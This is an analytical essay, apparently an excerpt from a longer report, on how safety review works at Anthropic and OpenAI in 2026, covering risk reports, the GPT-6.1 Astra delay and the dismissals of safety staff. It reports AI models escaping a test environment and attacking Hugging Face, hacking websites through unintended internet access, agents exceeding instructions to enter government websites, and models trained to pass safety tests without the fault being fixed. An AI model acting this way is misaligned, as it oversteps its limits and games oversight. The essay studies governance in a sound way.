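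Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's individual arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but that the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. METR had criticised overconfidence in the earlier reports, though nothing shows that this caused the change.

Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had revealed so much that it could have kept private. The company disclosed that agents had worked without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources, and that grading during training had put pressure on its models' written reasoning. Questions from METR, an outside critic, had helped Anthropic notice this second kind of problem in 2025, but that evidently did not prevent all later cases.

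Mowshowitz was less convinced by the argument that monitoring would catch a badly behaved model. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when similar trouble at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. Mowshowitz also complained that the report conceded versions of several of his objections without changing its conclusions. Written criticism generally has this weakness, because a writer can acknowledge a problem in one chapter and ignore it in the summary. A decision-maker who hears both sides can ask how the concession affects the conclusion.

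Anthropic's practice of including a review by Claude may help a little. Claude's review of the August report repeated one of Mowshowitz's worries, that a company may train a model to do well on its safety tests without removing the underlying fault. But Anthropic trains the reviewer, so any blind spot from its training methods could also affect the review.

### OpenAI before 2026

OpenAI's earlier disputes show that a formal power may have little effect without support. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm later concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so this was not a dispute about a release. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's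 research on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed his team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

### The Preparedness team

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI reorganised the staff who assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

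Both accounts describe senior staff who each handle one kind of risk within existing teams, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. The outlet that published Constantin's article later admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

A specialist who works beside engineers every day may hear of a problem sooner than a separate team would. But as Constantin points out, no single team then sees all the risks together. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at avoiding monitors might still be dangerous because it can combine the two. Jain could bring the assessments together if she had the time and staff. The timing of the change looks bad, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to silence anyone. A company might also reorganise because its earlier arrangements had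 failed to prevent an incident.

### A worried director

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined its non-profit board and its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

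These figures concern AI in general, so they don't show how Christiano would vote on a particular model. But they do show that the committee has a member who publicly disagreed with the industry's course before he joined. In Nemeth's experiments, sincere dissenters prompted more thought than devil's advocates did. Christiano also has the technical knowledge, often lacking in outside directors, to question a safety case closely.

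Christiano could still change his mind as he gets to know the executives, or be outvoted. He wrote that his arrival was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, his appointment is promising, but the committee's later decisions will matter more.

### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

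On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would delay its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised security concerns. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), Jain said that the model fell slightly short of the company's safety standard. It was less likely to give up on a task, and OpenAI had to weigh that benefit against the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions.

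This is the clearest public case of safety advice prevailing at a developer. The researchers had no veto, yet the company held back a product. OpenAI's specialists in catastrophic risk reported to Jain, who explained the decision, after the summer's reorganisation. Safety staff evidently still had some influence after that change.

But conditions that month favoured the researchers. A week earlier OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. Altman had publicly urged the industry to slow down. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while technology companies faced pressure over the misuse of their models. A delay therefore had advantages as well as drawbacks for the executives. The same warning might have failed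 if only the safety staff had wanted to wait.

Outsiders also can't tell from the company's announcement whether the delay was correct, because it omits the test results that would help them judge. A more persistent agent may be more useful and also more likely to force its way past a restriction. If extra safeguards would have made little difference, the delay was a false block.

### Three dismissals

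Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Balesni had worked on tests of whether models behave as intended. They gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council.

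They described the dispute as one about confidential information and did not claim that OpenAI had punished them for opposing a release. They denied telling The Information, a news website, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Korbak and Balesni had dealt with people outside OpenAI, but the letter says this was part of their jobs and followed the rules at the time. Balesni had kept his managers informed and believed that senior people supported his work. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that she had asked the company to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

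The letter responds to accusations without including OpenAI's own statement of them, so readers cannot tell from it who was right. A company has legitimate reasons to protect confidential plans, and even a well-meaning employee can share too much. But if OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation, as the letter says, staff could have broken a rule they had no way of knowing.

Korbak and colleagues warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. This fear would probably harm outside review most. METR found the error in Anthropic's pilot report by asking people inside the company detailed questions, and it would learn little from employees who thought they might be fired for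 a frank answer.

The three said they had previously been free to raise concerns and disagree openly. This is useful evidence about the earlier culture, since people who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their employer. They asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Clear rules would also protect confidential information, because staff would know what they must not share.

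### Why a missing veto is hard to interpret

No review body in these cases openly stopped a release that management wanted. OpenAI presented the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra as its own decision, and METR had no power to stop Anthropic's models. The lack of vetoes could mean that the committees with veto power are too weak to use it, or that executives never propose a release they expect a committee to block.

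Chance is a third explanation. In the earlier example of 100 releases, an independent safety team with a veto stopped 10.2 that the executive wanted. At that rate, the chance that it would stop none of the next ten is

(1 − 0.102)¹⁰ ≈ 34%

Over twenty releases, the chance of no veto falls to about 12 per cent. If outsiders heard of only half the vetoes, they would have a 35 per cent chance of hearing of none. Developers make few major releases each year, so even an active and independent committee could go a long time without a publicly known veto.

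A veto might also look like an ordinary business decision. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than the company's Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for not releasing it, including that the company built it for specialised internal work, that it was too dangerous to sell, or that selling it would help rivals advance faster. Outsiders would have seen the same result if a safety reviewer had objected to a release.

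An outsider can't tell a weak committee from one that deters bad proposals without knowing what management intended before the reviewers became involved. For GPT-6.1 Astra, a dated launch plan and the researchers' first written warning would show whether the warning changed the plan. The committee's minutes would show whether executives had expected it to step in.

### How the cases became public

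Anthropic chose to publish its risk reports and invite METR to review them, and it had some control over what METR saw. METR's review of the February 2026 report covered automated research but not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and METR noted that it lacked expertise in those fields. METR's agreement about automated research is therefore not evidence of whether Anthropic's other arguments were sound.

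Much of the information about OpenAI came out through the press. The Financial Times reported the reorganisation before the company discussed it, and the Wall Street Journal was the first to report the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. The three dismissed employees said they had not told the press about their dismissal, and wrote their letter only after the news was out.

A company is more likely to invite a critic when it expects to withstand the criticism, while journalists are more likely to hear about an objection after a quarrel. The contrast between Anthropic's orderly reviews and OpenAI's public disputes may therefore exaggerate how much the two companies differ. Anthropic's safety staff may have lost arguments without anyone leaking them, and OpenAI's may have won many that nobody thought worth reporting.
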